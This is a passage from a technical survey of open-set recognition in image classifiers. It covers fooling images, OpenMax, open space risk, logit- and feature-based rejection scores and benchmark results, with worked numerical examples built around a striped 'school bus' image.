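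Another weakness of the original fooling images as a test of human vision is that they often fail to fool a second network. If networks disagree about an image, a human disagreement with one of them means little. For the last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues therefore searched 10,000 evolved images for 20 that at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. People still agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, and slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competitive. People also agreed more with one another than with the networks.

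In 2020, Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people and the networks of the time categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. All ten networks they tested were convolutional and trained on ImageNet. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* reports that vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and text, come closer to human response patterns. It also warns that claims of human-level machine vision often rely on closed-set tasks, which can't show whether people and networks differ in how readily they reject all the available labels.

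### Where the two groups agree

The dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Firestone wrote in his review that low average agreement is compatible with his and Zhou's conclusion, which was only that people can guess the machine's labels better than researchers had assumed. He quoted a message in which Nguyen conceded that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. In their reply, Dujmović and colleagues accepted that their results fit Zhou and Firestone's modest conclusion, but rejected the 2019 paper's stronger wording, such as "surprisingly universal agreement", and its suggestion that the agreement goes beyond superficial features.

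Both groups think participants were making educated guesses, and both accept that people cannot decipher some fooling images at all. Dujmović and colleagues stress that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images in an experiment with 48 labels, and that a few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, depict the labelled object. Firestone replied that the other 27 images are a majority, and that agreement was significantly above chance for 41 of the 48 when there were only two labels.

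People and networks may use the same superficial features to label an image. The network's school bus logit probably rises because of the colour and spacing of the bars, which are superficial features of a school bus. Someone who guesses "school bus" because the picture is yellow and black is therefore probably using some of the same evidence as the network. The similarity is limited, because for a person the same evidence might fit a taxi or a bee almost as well.

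### People with a "cannot tell" button

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) started with small CIFAR-10 photographs that a ResNet-18 network labelled correctly, then changed the pixels drastically while keeping the network's label the same. As the changes grew, the objects became lost in coloured noise. Participants saw one image at a time, with buttons for the ten classes and another for "Cannot tell".

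Only five people took part in this pilot study. The table converts Borji's percentages into numbers of answers. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in those values.

| Size of change | Named correctly | Named wrongly | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original photograph) | 34 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
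| 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

At the two largest sizes, people chose "Cannot tell" in 28 of 35 cases, while the network kept its original label with almost 100% confidence. At the middle sizes, people still named quite a few images wrongly, even though they could choose "Cannot tell".

Borji kept only images that the network still gave their original label, which guaranteed its perfect score, so only the human responses are informative. At the largest changes, random noise of the same size reduced human accuracy about as much as Borji's changes did, so accuracy may have fallen simply because so little of the photograph was left. Unlike the striped bus, each image began as a picture of a real object.

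Borji then tested whether the network could reject these images using a threshold on either softmax confidence or the logit-based energy score. He set each threshold to reject 5% of ordinary photographs. Neither threshold rejected any of the altered images. At the same setting, the confidence threshold rejected 53% of house-number photographs, so it could reject some unfamiliar images.

A third score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, accounting for the spread of those features. It rejected every altered image until Borji changed the procedure to also keep the features close to a known class. The rejection rate then fell to 0%, and at least 99% of the images still kept their label.

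These results are evidence against the idea that a network would respond as people do if it could reject images. ResNet-18 could reject images using a confidence threshold, but it would still have accepted images that people mostly declined to name. People and networks can use some of the same colours and edges, and even prefer the same label on a short list, but still differ greatly in how readily they answer "none of these". Neither Zhou and Firestone nor Dujmović and colleagues offered that answer, so the size of this difference has not been measured for the striped school bus.

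## Bounding each class: open space risk and OpenMax

A classifier could reject striped cloth if the region it labels "school bus" ended close to the school buses in its training data. Open space is the part of the input or feature space that lies far from all training examples. Scheirer and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label in open space, so training should penalise it for doing that.

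### Open space risk

To mark out open space, Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), put a ball of radius $r$ around every known training example. A very large ball $S_o$ contains all of these, and open space $O$ is whatever part of $S_o$ lies outside the small balls. For a single class, let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier accepts $x$ as a member and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is then

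$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

This is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. A classifier could keep it at zero by accepting only a tiny region around one bus, so Scheirer's group add the error on the training data, $R_E$, and look for the classifier with the lowest total:

$$\min_f \; R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

The constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much training errors count. Suppose an image has a single feature, the amount of yellow and black banding, which runs from 0 to 100. Ten training buses are spread evenly between 60 and 70, and an eleventh is at 85. With $r = 2$, the space near known buses runs from 58 to 72 and from 83 to 87, a total of 18 units. In the table, $R_E$ is the share of training buses that the classifier misses.

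| Accepted values | Open space risk | Buses missed | Total, $\lambda_r = 1$ | Total, $\lambda_r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and above | 27 of 45 units, 60% | none | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 58 to 87 | 11 of 29 units, 38% | none | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 58 to 72 | 0% | 1 of 11, 9% | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If $\lambda_r$ is 1, the best choice is to give up the unusual bus at 85. If it is 10, it is better to include that bus and accept the empty stretch between 72 and 83. The rule "55 and above" is not the best choice for either value, and it gets worse if the feature can take larger values. With a maximum of 1,000 instead of 100, its open space risk rises to 98%, while the risk for the other two rules doesn't change.

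Scheirer's group call this ratio only one theoretical possibility. They assume that all labels are equally plausible far from the data, but a constant probability can't add up to one over an infinite space, so they compare volumes instead. Volume doesn't reflect how often each kind of image occurs, so a region of static counts as much as an equally large region of tractors, even though a camera on a road will record far more tractors than static.

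### From a half-space to a slab

"55 and above" is a linear classifier with one feature. With many features, a linear classifier computes their weighted sum and accepts the image if the sum exceeds a threshold. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a plane, and the classifier accepts everything on one side of it, a region called a half-space.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) places this plane to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups of training examples. If the groups are buses and other vehicles, the training examples again set no limit on the side away from the other vehicles, so the bus region extends infinitely in that direction.

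Scheirer's group calculated how much of such a region is open space. Suppose that the training data fill a ball of radius $r_y$, that a larger ball around the same centre has radius $r_o$, and that the plane passes through the centre. In $d$ dimensions, the open share of the accepted half is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^d$$

This share approaches 100% as the number of dimensions grows, as in the earlier example of buses that fill half the width of their region. One set of image features in the experiments had 3,780 dimensions.

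Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first, on the far side of the known examples. The classifier then accepts only the slab between the two planes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ordinary linear SVM and compute its score for every training example.
2. Leave one plane at the SVM's boundary and put the other at the highest-scoring example of the class.
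3. Move each plane from one training score to the next, in or out, as long as this lowers the sum of open space risk and training error.
4. Shift both planes slightly into the gap before the next example, by an amount that the user sets.

For a slab of width $w$ around examples that span a width $w_+$, the main part of the risk in step 3 is $w/w_+ + w_+/w$. This sum equals 2 when the slab fits the examples exactly and 2.5 when the slab is twice or half as wide, so it is larger for fits that are too loose or too tight.

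The slab limits the class in only one direction. With two features, it is a strip of fixed width and infinite length, so an image inside it can be arbitrarily far from every known bus. The slab still has a low open space risk because its share of a large ball's volume shrinks towards zero as the ball grows.

The group compared classifiers on such problems using the F-measure instead of accuracy. If a system finds one of 100 buses and correctly rejects 100,000 other images, its accuracy is 99.9%. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that the system accepts). Here precision is 100% and recall is 1%, so the F-measure is only 2%.

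In one experiment, the classifiers had to pick out faces of 12 known people. When the test contained only those 12, the 1-vs-set machine and the ordinary SVM had similarly high F-measures. The researchers then added up to 82 strangers. With all 94 people in the test, the openness formula from the first section gives

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 12}{94 + 12}} = 52\%$$

As strangers were added, the 1-vs-set machine gained a large lead. It also did better at recognising objects, with training images from Caltech 256 and unknown objects from ImageNet. In the most open setting, it wrongly accepted 8,129 fewer images than a linear SVM over the whole series of tests. However, its F-measure fell as openness increased, and the group called it "only a first step". All of these experiments used hand-designed features, such as counts of edge directions, rather than features learned by a deep network.

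### How OpenMax works

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) applied the idea to AlexNet. Its method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax at the end of a trained network and needs no retraining. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes OpenMax as the first deep open-set classifier that did not use background samples, which are training images from outside the known classes.

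OpenMax uses an image's activation vector, which here is the list of its 1,000 logits. Bendale and Boult observed that the smaller logits also carry information. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish as well as the one for "hammerhead". The search for fooling images only had to raise one class's probability, which didn't require reproducing the rest of this pattern. Lowering the other logits could even help, because it makes the softmax denominator smaller. A photograph of a school bus probably raises the logits for other large vehicles too, but a pattern of bars might not.

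The preparation happens once, after training. For each class, the program collects the training images that the network labels correctly and averages their activation vectors. It then measures how far each of these images lies from the average and fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. The Weibull is a standard distribution for extreme values, such as the strongest wind of each year. The fit gives the probability that an image at distance $d$ is an outlier for the class:

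$$P_{\text{out}}(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d - \tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}}$$

The probability is zero at distances below $\tau$. If the fit gives $\tau = 10$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 2$, the probability is 22% at a distance of 11, 63% at 12 and 98% at 14. Each class has its own fit because some classes are more spread out than others.

For a new image, OpenMax goes through these steps:

1. Take the ten classes with the highest logits and measure the image's distance from the average of each.
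2. Multiply the logit of the class in rank $i$ by $\omega_i = 1 - \frac{10 - i}{10}\,P_{\text{out}}$, so that a distant image loses much of its score.
3. Add up everything removed in step 2 and make the total the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
4. Apply the softmax to all 1,001 logits.
5. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

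(The algorithm as printed has the exponential alone where step 2 has $P_{\text{out}}$. That would cut the scores of typical images and spare those of distant ones, contrary to the paper's own description.)

In an earlier example, the striped image had logits of 12 for school bus, 5 for taxi and 4 for bee. With only these three classes, ordinary softmax gives "school bus" a probability of 99.9%. Suppose the image is so far from the average bus that OpenMax keeps only a tenth of the bus logit, the largest cut that step 2 allows. The bus logit falls to 1.2 and the other 10.8 goes to "unknown". The table shows this case and some milder ones, with the taxi and bee logits unchanged.

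| Share of bus score kept | Bus logit | Unknown logit | School bus | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 80.5% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 10.8 | 0.0% | 99.6% |

The exponential that gave the bus such a high probability now raises the probability of "unknown" instead, and most of the change happens around the halfway point. In practice OpenMax would also check the distances for taxi and bee, and anything it removed from their logits would raise "unknown" further. Including the other 997 classes, each with a logit of 0, lowers "unknown" in the last row only to 97.6%.

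Unlike the softmax, OpenMax gives different probabilities when every logit changes by the same amount. Lowering all three logits by 10 reduces the bus logit to 2. If OpenMax keeps a tenth of that, "unknown" gets the other 1.8 and a probability of 83%, down from 99.6%. Images of unknown objects often have low logits for every class, and some lie too close to a class average for the distance test to reject them. Bendale and Boult therefore kept the probability threshold in step 5 as a second check.

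### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with the same Caffe copy of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues had fooled. The 80,000 test images came from three sources:

- 50,000 were ImageNet validation photographs of the 1,000 known classes.
- 15,000 were photographs from about 360 classes that had been part of the 2010 ImageNet competition but not the 2012 one.
- 15,000 were fooling images from Nguyen's group, 15 for each known class, made by evolution or gradient ascent.

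OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than plain AlexNet, which can't reject anything, and 3,450 more than softmax with the best confidence threshold. AlexNet labels about 57% of validation photographs correctly and gets all 30,000 unknown images wrong, so it should be right on about 36% of the whole set. Adding the reported gains gives about 44% for thresholded softmax and 48% for OpenMax. Thresholding softmax alone therefore gave more than half of OpenMax's improvement over AlexNet. The F-measure was 0.595 for OpenMax and 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine that used the same activation vectors.

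For one fooling image, softmax gave "baseball" a probability of 100% and OpenMax gave it 0%, while both gave it 94% for a real photograph of a baseball. The results for fooling images are not split by class, so they don't show what happened to the ones labelled "school bus".

OpenMax was much better at rejecting fooling images than photographs of unknown classes. An unknown class often resembles a known one, and then the whole pattern of logits is similar. For example, OpenMax labelled a subway train "streetcar" with a probability of 64%, higher than the 52% from softmax. In the running example, the tractor may therefore be harder to reject than the striped cloth.

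The method also rejects some photographs of known classes. One picture labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also showed a jeep. OpenMax rejected the picture because its logits matched neither class's average, but accepted separate crops of the jeep and the lizard. Here, rejection may be more sensible than the benchmark's single label. Fitting the Weibull to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more known ones, and the F-measure dropped.

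OpenMax computes its averages and Weibull fits without unknown images, but choosing its settings well requires some. Bendale and Boult recommend picking the number of distances, the number of top classes and the threshold by trying combinations on training images plus a sample of unknown ones. They did not use fooling images to choose the threshold, so the good results on fooling images don't come from tuning the threshold on them.

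The OpenMax test left out adversarial examples because the result would have depended mostly on which ones were made. If an altered image of a hammerhead is labelled a great white shark, its logits fit the new label well and OpenMax will probably accept it. A hammerhead relabelled as a baseball would be easier to catch.

### What the proof covers

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* also proves that OpenMax limits open space risk. A class's score falls as an activation vector moves away from the class average, so the vectors that score above a threshold all lie in a bounded region around that average. Bendale and Boult's 2015 paper had already shown that a finite combination of such regions is also bounded, and that a suitable threshold can reduce open space risk to any level, even zero.

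Such a threshold exists, but it may not be useful. The 2015 paper warns that, where the risk is zero, "there may be minimal or no generalization ability". A system that accepts only near-copies of its training images of buses won't label striped cloth a bus, but it will also reject most new photographs of buses. The proof therefore doesn't predict the F-measure of 0.595 or any other result on real images.

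The bound on open space risk also applies only to distances between activation vectors. The 2015 paper shows that such a bound carries back from transformed features to the original ones if the transformation is linear, but a deep network is not linear. Bendale and Boult chose to measure distance between activation vectors because a limit on pixel distance would not exclude an adversarial example, whose pixels are very close to those of a real photograph.

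Many different images can satisfy the same limit on the logits. AlexNet turns 154,587 pixel values into 1,000 logits, which respond almost linearly to small changes in the pixels. An image can therefore change slightly in at least 153,587 independent directions (154,587 minus 1,000) with almost no effect on its logits. Larger changes can also leave the logits similar, as when a network responds the same way to yellow and black bands whether or not they are part of a bus.

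If a striped image has the same activation vector as an average school bus, its distance from that average is zero, so OpenMax does not reduce its bus score. A tighter threshold would reject real buses first. The fooling images in the ImageNet test were easier to reject because the search had optimised them against softmax and did not reward matching a class average. Bendale and Boult hoped that any image with the right score for all 1,000 classes would also look right to people. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenMax rejected two patterned fooling images but was as vulnerable as softmax when an image's logits were made to resemble a class average. The Mahalanobis test, which uses a different distance measure, has the same weakness. It accepted Borji's altered photographs when their features stayed close to a known class.

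OpenMax can't repair this, because it starts from the features the network has already learned. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* lists OpenMax's failure to improve those features as one of its limits. Boult co-authored both the 2013 formalisation and OpenMax. In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), he and his colleagues wrote that open-set algorithms have provable bounds on the risk from unknown classes, but judged existing techniques insufficient for handling unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

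## Scores that decide when to reject an image

OpenMax and most later methods for rejecting unknown images work on an already trained network. They compute a rejection score from the network's logits or features, and the score is higher for images that look more like the known classes.

### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest score is the confidence, which researchers also call the maximum softmax probability. The maximum logit skips the softmax and takes the highest raw score. The energy score combines all the logits:

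$$S_{\text{conf}} = \max_k p_k \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed the negative energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). Energy is lower for familiar data, as *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains, so the score is higher.

| Logits for 1,000 classes | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
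|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 5, 4 and 997 zeros | 99.27% | 12 | 12.0 |
| The same, each lowered by 10 | 99.27% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 zeros | 0.1% | 0 | 6.9 |

Softmax could not tell the first two rows apart. The exponentials in the first row add up to 163,955, and the natural logarithm of that is 12.0. Lowering every logit by 10 divides the sum by $e^{10}$, so the energy score drops by exactly 10. It recovers the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards:

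$$\log S_{\text{conf}} = S_{\text{logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

When all logits fall together, both terms on the right fall by the same amount and the confidence stays put.

The third row shows that the energy score and the maximum logit can conflict. A thousand logits of zero give an energy score of 6.9, so an energy threshold of 5 would accept an image for which the network gives every class the same score, and reject the one in the second row.

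*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that unknown images tend to produce smaller feature values. Smaller features give smaller logits, so the level of the logits may help identify unknown images, even though the training loss doesn't directly control it. The softmax hides most of this difference. However, a striped pattern that strongly activates the features for a bus can also get a high logit.

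### Distances between features

Other scores use the feature values $v$ directly. The Mahalanobis score measures how far $v$ lies from the nearest class average $\mu_k$:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_k\,(v - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary among known images. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that differs from the class average by 5 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 25, but the same difference in only the second feature gives 0.25, because known images often vary that much in the second feature.

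The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to stored training examples instead of averages:

$$S_{\text{NN}} = -\lVert v - v_{(m)} \rVert$$

Here $v_{(m)}$ is the $m$-th closest training example. If photographs of buses form two clusters, front views and side views, their average may lie in an empty area between the clusters. An image in that area would do well on the Mahalanobis score but badly on this one.

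Another score measures how much of $v$ lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most. This amount is called the residual, and ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines it with the logits.

Distance scores can respond to missing parts. If a typical bus has feature values of 3 for bands, 2 for windows and 1 for wheels, plain stripes might have 3, 0 and 0. The zeros subtract nothing from the bus logit, but they increase the distance from the average bus. This helps less if many real bus photographs also lack visible windows and wheels.

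### Better classifiers and better rejection

Vaze's group asked whether open-set recognition needs special methods. They trained a small network on benchmarks that hold back some classes as unknown, using ordinary softmax training and two versions of ARPL, a dedicated open-set method. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for separating known from unknown classes was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

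They repeated the comparison with a range of networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The unknown images came from two sets of 1,000 other ImageNet classes, an "easy" set far from the known classes in WordNet's hierarchy and a "hard" set close to them. The correlation was 0.63 for the easy set and 0.88 for the hard one. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

If accuracy and rejection improve together, ordinary improvements in training should also help a model reject unknown images. The group trained for longer, varied the training images more and used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The table gives AUROC on two of the small benchmarks.

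| System | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, as earlier work reported it | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| Confidence, with better training | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| Maximum logit, with better training | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| ARPL with generated "confusing" examples, better training | 93.9% | 82.5% |

Most of the gain came from the training and only a little from the change of score. Averaged over six benchmarks, the maximum logit and the dedicated method differed by 0.03 percentage points. Some earlier progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better ordinary classification, especially since many papers didn't report accuracy on the known classes.

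Vaze and colleagues suggest calibration as an explanation. With unlimited data, the usual training loss leads to confidences that match how often the network is right, so a better classifier should be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. But that guarantee covers only images from the known classes and doesn't limit the network's confidence on an image of a tractor, so the explanation is incomplete.

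On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy, using the maximum logit as the score, reached an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy unknown classes and 72.8% on the hard ones. If we pair a known image with a hard unknown one, the unknown image scores higher about 27% of the time.

The same experiments suggest that openness, the measure that Scheirer and colleagues based on the number of classes, is a poor guide to how hard open-set recognition is. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Choosing unknown classes that resemble the known ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points without changing openness.

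Later tests support the correlation, with exceptions. In *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026) studied networks that recognise actions in videos from one or five examples per class, and found correlations between 0.84 and 0.99 across five datasets. But each point in that comparison is a different dataset, and an easy dataset can raise both numbers without the network being any better.

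In one of their own results, the two measures moved in opposite directions. They added a small network that compares a video with the closest known class, and trained it with examples of unknown actions. On a dataset of two-person interactions, this raised AUROC from 74.7% to 92.3% for one of their models, while accuracy on the known classes fell from 95.1% to 93.3%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, compares 54 image classifiers. Among the weaker models, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy, but above roughly 75% accuracy it varied much more, depending on what else the model had trained on. AUROC jumped for models that had first trained on the full ImageNet database, from which the "unknown" test classes came. Because these models had already seen the unknown classes, a high score is little evidence of how they would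 handle new ones. Vaze and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with their vision transformer.

### Textures and classes that resemble known ones

Results depend heavily on the network, score and test images, so comparisons need a common setup. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides one and reports tests of nearly 40 methods on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It includes a "full-spectrum" test that also measures how systems handle known classes in changed conditions, such as a pencil sketch of a bus.

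More recently, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on photographs of textures, on plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, and on ImageNet-OOD, a hand-selected set of 31,807 photographs from 637 other ImageNet classes. The table shows FPR95 for the confidence score, where lower is better.

| Network | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 70.3% | 77.4% |
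| ConvNeXt V2-L | 55.1% | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 48.0% | 44.8% | 56.2% |

All three networks rejected textures more easily than the new ImageNet classes, but the best of them still accepted almost half of the textures at a threshold that keeps 95% of known images. The share of unknown images accepted at that threshold, called FPR95, averaged 66.5% across all 14 models and three test sets.

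Chen and colleagues used AUROC to compare scores on harder tests, in which the unknown classes resemble the known ones. All the scores used the same DINOv2 features with a simple classifier on top.

| Score | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet, hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.2% | 64.8% | 84.6% |
| Maximum logit | 83.6% | 56.5% | 89.9% |
| Energy | 83.1% | 55.5% | 90.1% |
| ViM | 82.6% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

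No score is best on all three datasets. The maximum logit does better than confidence on ImageNet, as it did for Vaze's group, but worse on birds and aircraft. The energy score is barely better than guessing on aircraft. Vaze's group got between 82% and 91% on aircraft with a ResNet-50, an older and weaker network than DINOv2. But they had trained it on the known aircraft, whereas Chen's group left the DINOv2 features unchanged. Features suited to the task may matter more here than the choice of score.

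### Known objects in the "unknown" images

A benchmark photograph labelled as a flower from an unknown class may also show a bee. If "bee" is a known class, a system that accepts the photograph and labels it "bee" is right, but the benchmark counts its answer as an error.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 supposedly unknown images contain known objects. At the FPR95 threshold, a perfect system would accept about 95 of these and none of the other 900, yet its FPR95 would be 9.5%. A system that accepts 20% of the truly unknown images would score 27.5%. The ranking of systems can also change, because wrongly rejecting known objects in these images, such as bees on flowers, improves a system's score.

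*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) introduced a cleaner test set called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), its creators inspected every image to confirm that it shows no known object. They also cleaned parts of older test sets. Many detection methods worked better than their published results had suggested.

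Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that many combinations of a detection method and a classifier failed even simple checks, which they call unit tests. A method that works with one network may therefore not work with another.

The same problem affects the result most relevant to the school bus. Li and colleagues tested the "striped" class of the texture photographs separately and found that all the logit-based scores they tried were about as good as random guessing. This isn't clear evidence that stripes alone pass for known objects, because some of the photographs may show real zebras or tigers. In Hoak and McDaniel's study, ResNet-50 gave one of those two labels to more than half of the striped photographs. Repeating the test without the animal photographs would show how much of the result remains.

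### Averages and searches

A system can have a low FPR95 on texture photographs and still fail on an image that someone found by searching for one that fools it, because FPR95 is an average over a fixed collection and a search has to find only one exception.

Imagine a system that wrongly accepts just 0.1% of some family of patterns, far better than any result above. If someone draws $n$ patterns at random and independently, the probability that at least one passes is

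$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

With 2,000 patterns, about the number of images per class in the 2014 CPPN search, this is already 86%. A real search does better than drawing patterns at random because it builds on each improvement.

The 2014 search raised only the softmax probability, so an energy threshold might reject some of its images. But someone could search for images with both a high softmax probability and a high energy score, which would pass both tests. Borji's altered photographs show that such images exist, since neither a confidence threshold nor an energy threshold rejected any of them.

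### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain when these scores work. On this view, a network rejects an image because familiar features are missing, not because it detects something new, so it will accept an unknown image that contains enough familiar features. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adopts the word, using "familiarity score" for any number that ranks images by how likely they are to belong to a known class, including the confidence.

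In an earlier example, bands added 9 to the bus logit, windows 3 and wheels 1, while the other 999 logits stayed at zero. The same numbers give these scores:

| Image | Features present | Bus logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus from the side | bands, windows, wheels | 13 | 13.0 |
| Yellow and black stripes | bands | 9 | 9.1 |
| School bus from the front | windows, wheels | 4 | 7.0 |
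| Tractor | windows, wheels | 4 | 7.0 |

An energy threshold of 8 correctly rejects the tractor, but it wrongly rejects a real bus and accepts the striped pattern. Attaching a plough wouldn't change the tractor's score if the network has no feature for ploughs.

The hypothesis fits the findings that unknown images tend to have smaller feature values, that textures are easier to reject than look-alike classes, and that stripes can get the label "school bus" without windows or wheels. It fits the static and the scattered dots less well, because people see nothing familiar in them. The hypothesis could still cover the dots if "familiar" meant that an image activates the network's features, but it would then be nearly true by definition for the logit scores, since a high logit can only come from the features and offsets in the formula.

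To test the familiar-feature account properly, one would need to identify the features independently and then add or remove them. For the stripes, one could change the yellow to blue or bend the bars, and check whether the energy score falls as the pattern looks less like a bus. If the score stayed high after every such change, the account would be wrong for this image, or would at least have picked the wrong features.

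### Unknown birds that look like known ones

The same failure might occur without any search when an unknown class resembles a known one. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 species of bird and tested it on another 100. One of their examples is an unknown bird that resembles a nighthawk, a known class.

With a threshold on confidence, the system accepted 16.3% of all the unknown birds and 44.2% of those it classified with at least 90% confidence. The same threshold also rejected 23.8% of the known birds.

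The two percentages are related. The threshold must lie above 90%, since the system rejected more than half of the birds that reached 90%. Every bird it accepted therefore belongs to the high-confidence group. Out of 1,000 unknown birds, about 369 would get at least 90% confidence, and the system would accept 163 of those, or 44.2%. Perhaps more striking, the classifier gave at least 90% confidence to more than a third of the images of species it had never learned.

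The group argues for reporting the higher figure because many systems send uncertain cases to a person and act on confident ones automatically, so nobody checks their confident mistakes.

Their own method, EGUR-A, checks whether the image lies close to the predicted class's training examples, whether other classes are clearly further away, whether the nearest neighbours carry the same label, and whether that class's average is closer than those of other classes. It uses only the weakest result, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another, and combines it with the residual. The table gives the share of unknown images with confident predictions that each system accepted, with thresholds set so that every system rejected the same share of known images.

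| | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet, hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images rejected | 41.1% | 69.8% | 23.8% |
| Confidence | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy | 33.3% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
| EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepts the fewest confident unknown images in each column, though its lead over ViM is small. On aircraft it accepts slightly more unknown images overall than ViM (8.8% against 7.8%). The first row matters most for anyone who wants to use it. Few users would accept a system that rejects 70% of known aircraft to achieve a low error rate, and Chen's group themselves dismiss a ViM setting that rejects 84% as impractical.

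They also tested the bird and aircraft versions of EGUR-A on photographs of textures, and neither accepted any. At the same setting, the bird version accepted 19.8% of the confident unknown birds, so rejecting every texture was weak evidence that it could reject unknown birds.

### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that a better formula would not solve these problems. Logit scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known label fits, and distance scores measure how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the image comes from outside the known classes, and training a classifier only on known classes does not teach it to distinguish such images from uncertain or unusual examples of those classes.

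Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so the network has good reason to be uncertain and divides its probability among them. When only these photographs were compared with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of logit scores dropped to about 60%.

Unknown images can also have features that resemble those of a known class. The group trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The model didn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

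Researchers tried to measure the minimum error that any score would make with ImageNet networks. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which a real system could not do, and treated its remaining error as the minimum. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, this error was more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. They call it irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. Still, the error is notable because the classifier was trained with the correct answers.

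Much of the remaining error came from features that don't help separate known from unknown images. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required the unknown images. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same score worse on textures and iNaturalist. Combining feature and logit scores, as ViM does, didn't consistently help. Methods that measure uncertainty about a network's weights don't solve the problem either, because that uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while unknown objects remain just as common.

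The argument is convincing as a case against guarantees, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless. A score can measure the wrong quantity and still be closely related to the right one. The energy score's AUROC of 90% on hard ImageNet classes is well above chance, and the NINCO results suggest that contaminated test sets had made some methods look worse than they are. Li's group accept that training on more varied images generally helps, but they dispute that such gains will ever close the gap.

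EGUR-A partly meets their criticism, since it checks for evidence that an image belongs to the predicted class. But it uses fixed features, and Chen and colleagues concede that it can't separate unknown images from a known class when their features fully overlap. Li's group prefers methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from outside the training distribution, which requires either an assumption about what such images look like or some examples of them.

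## Training on examples of unknown images

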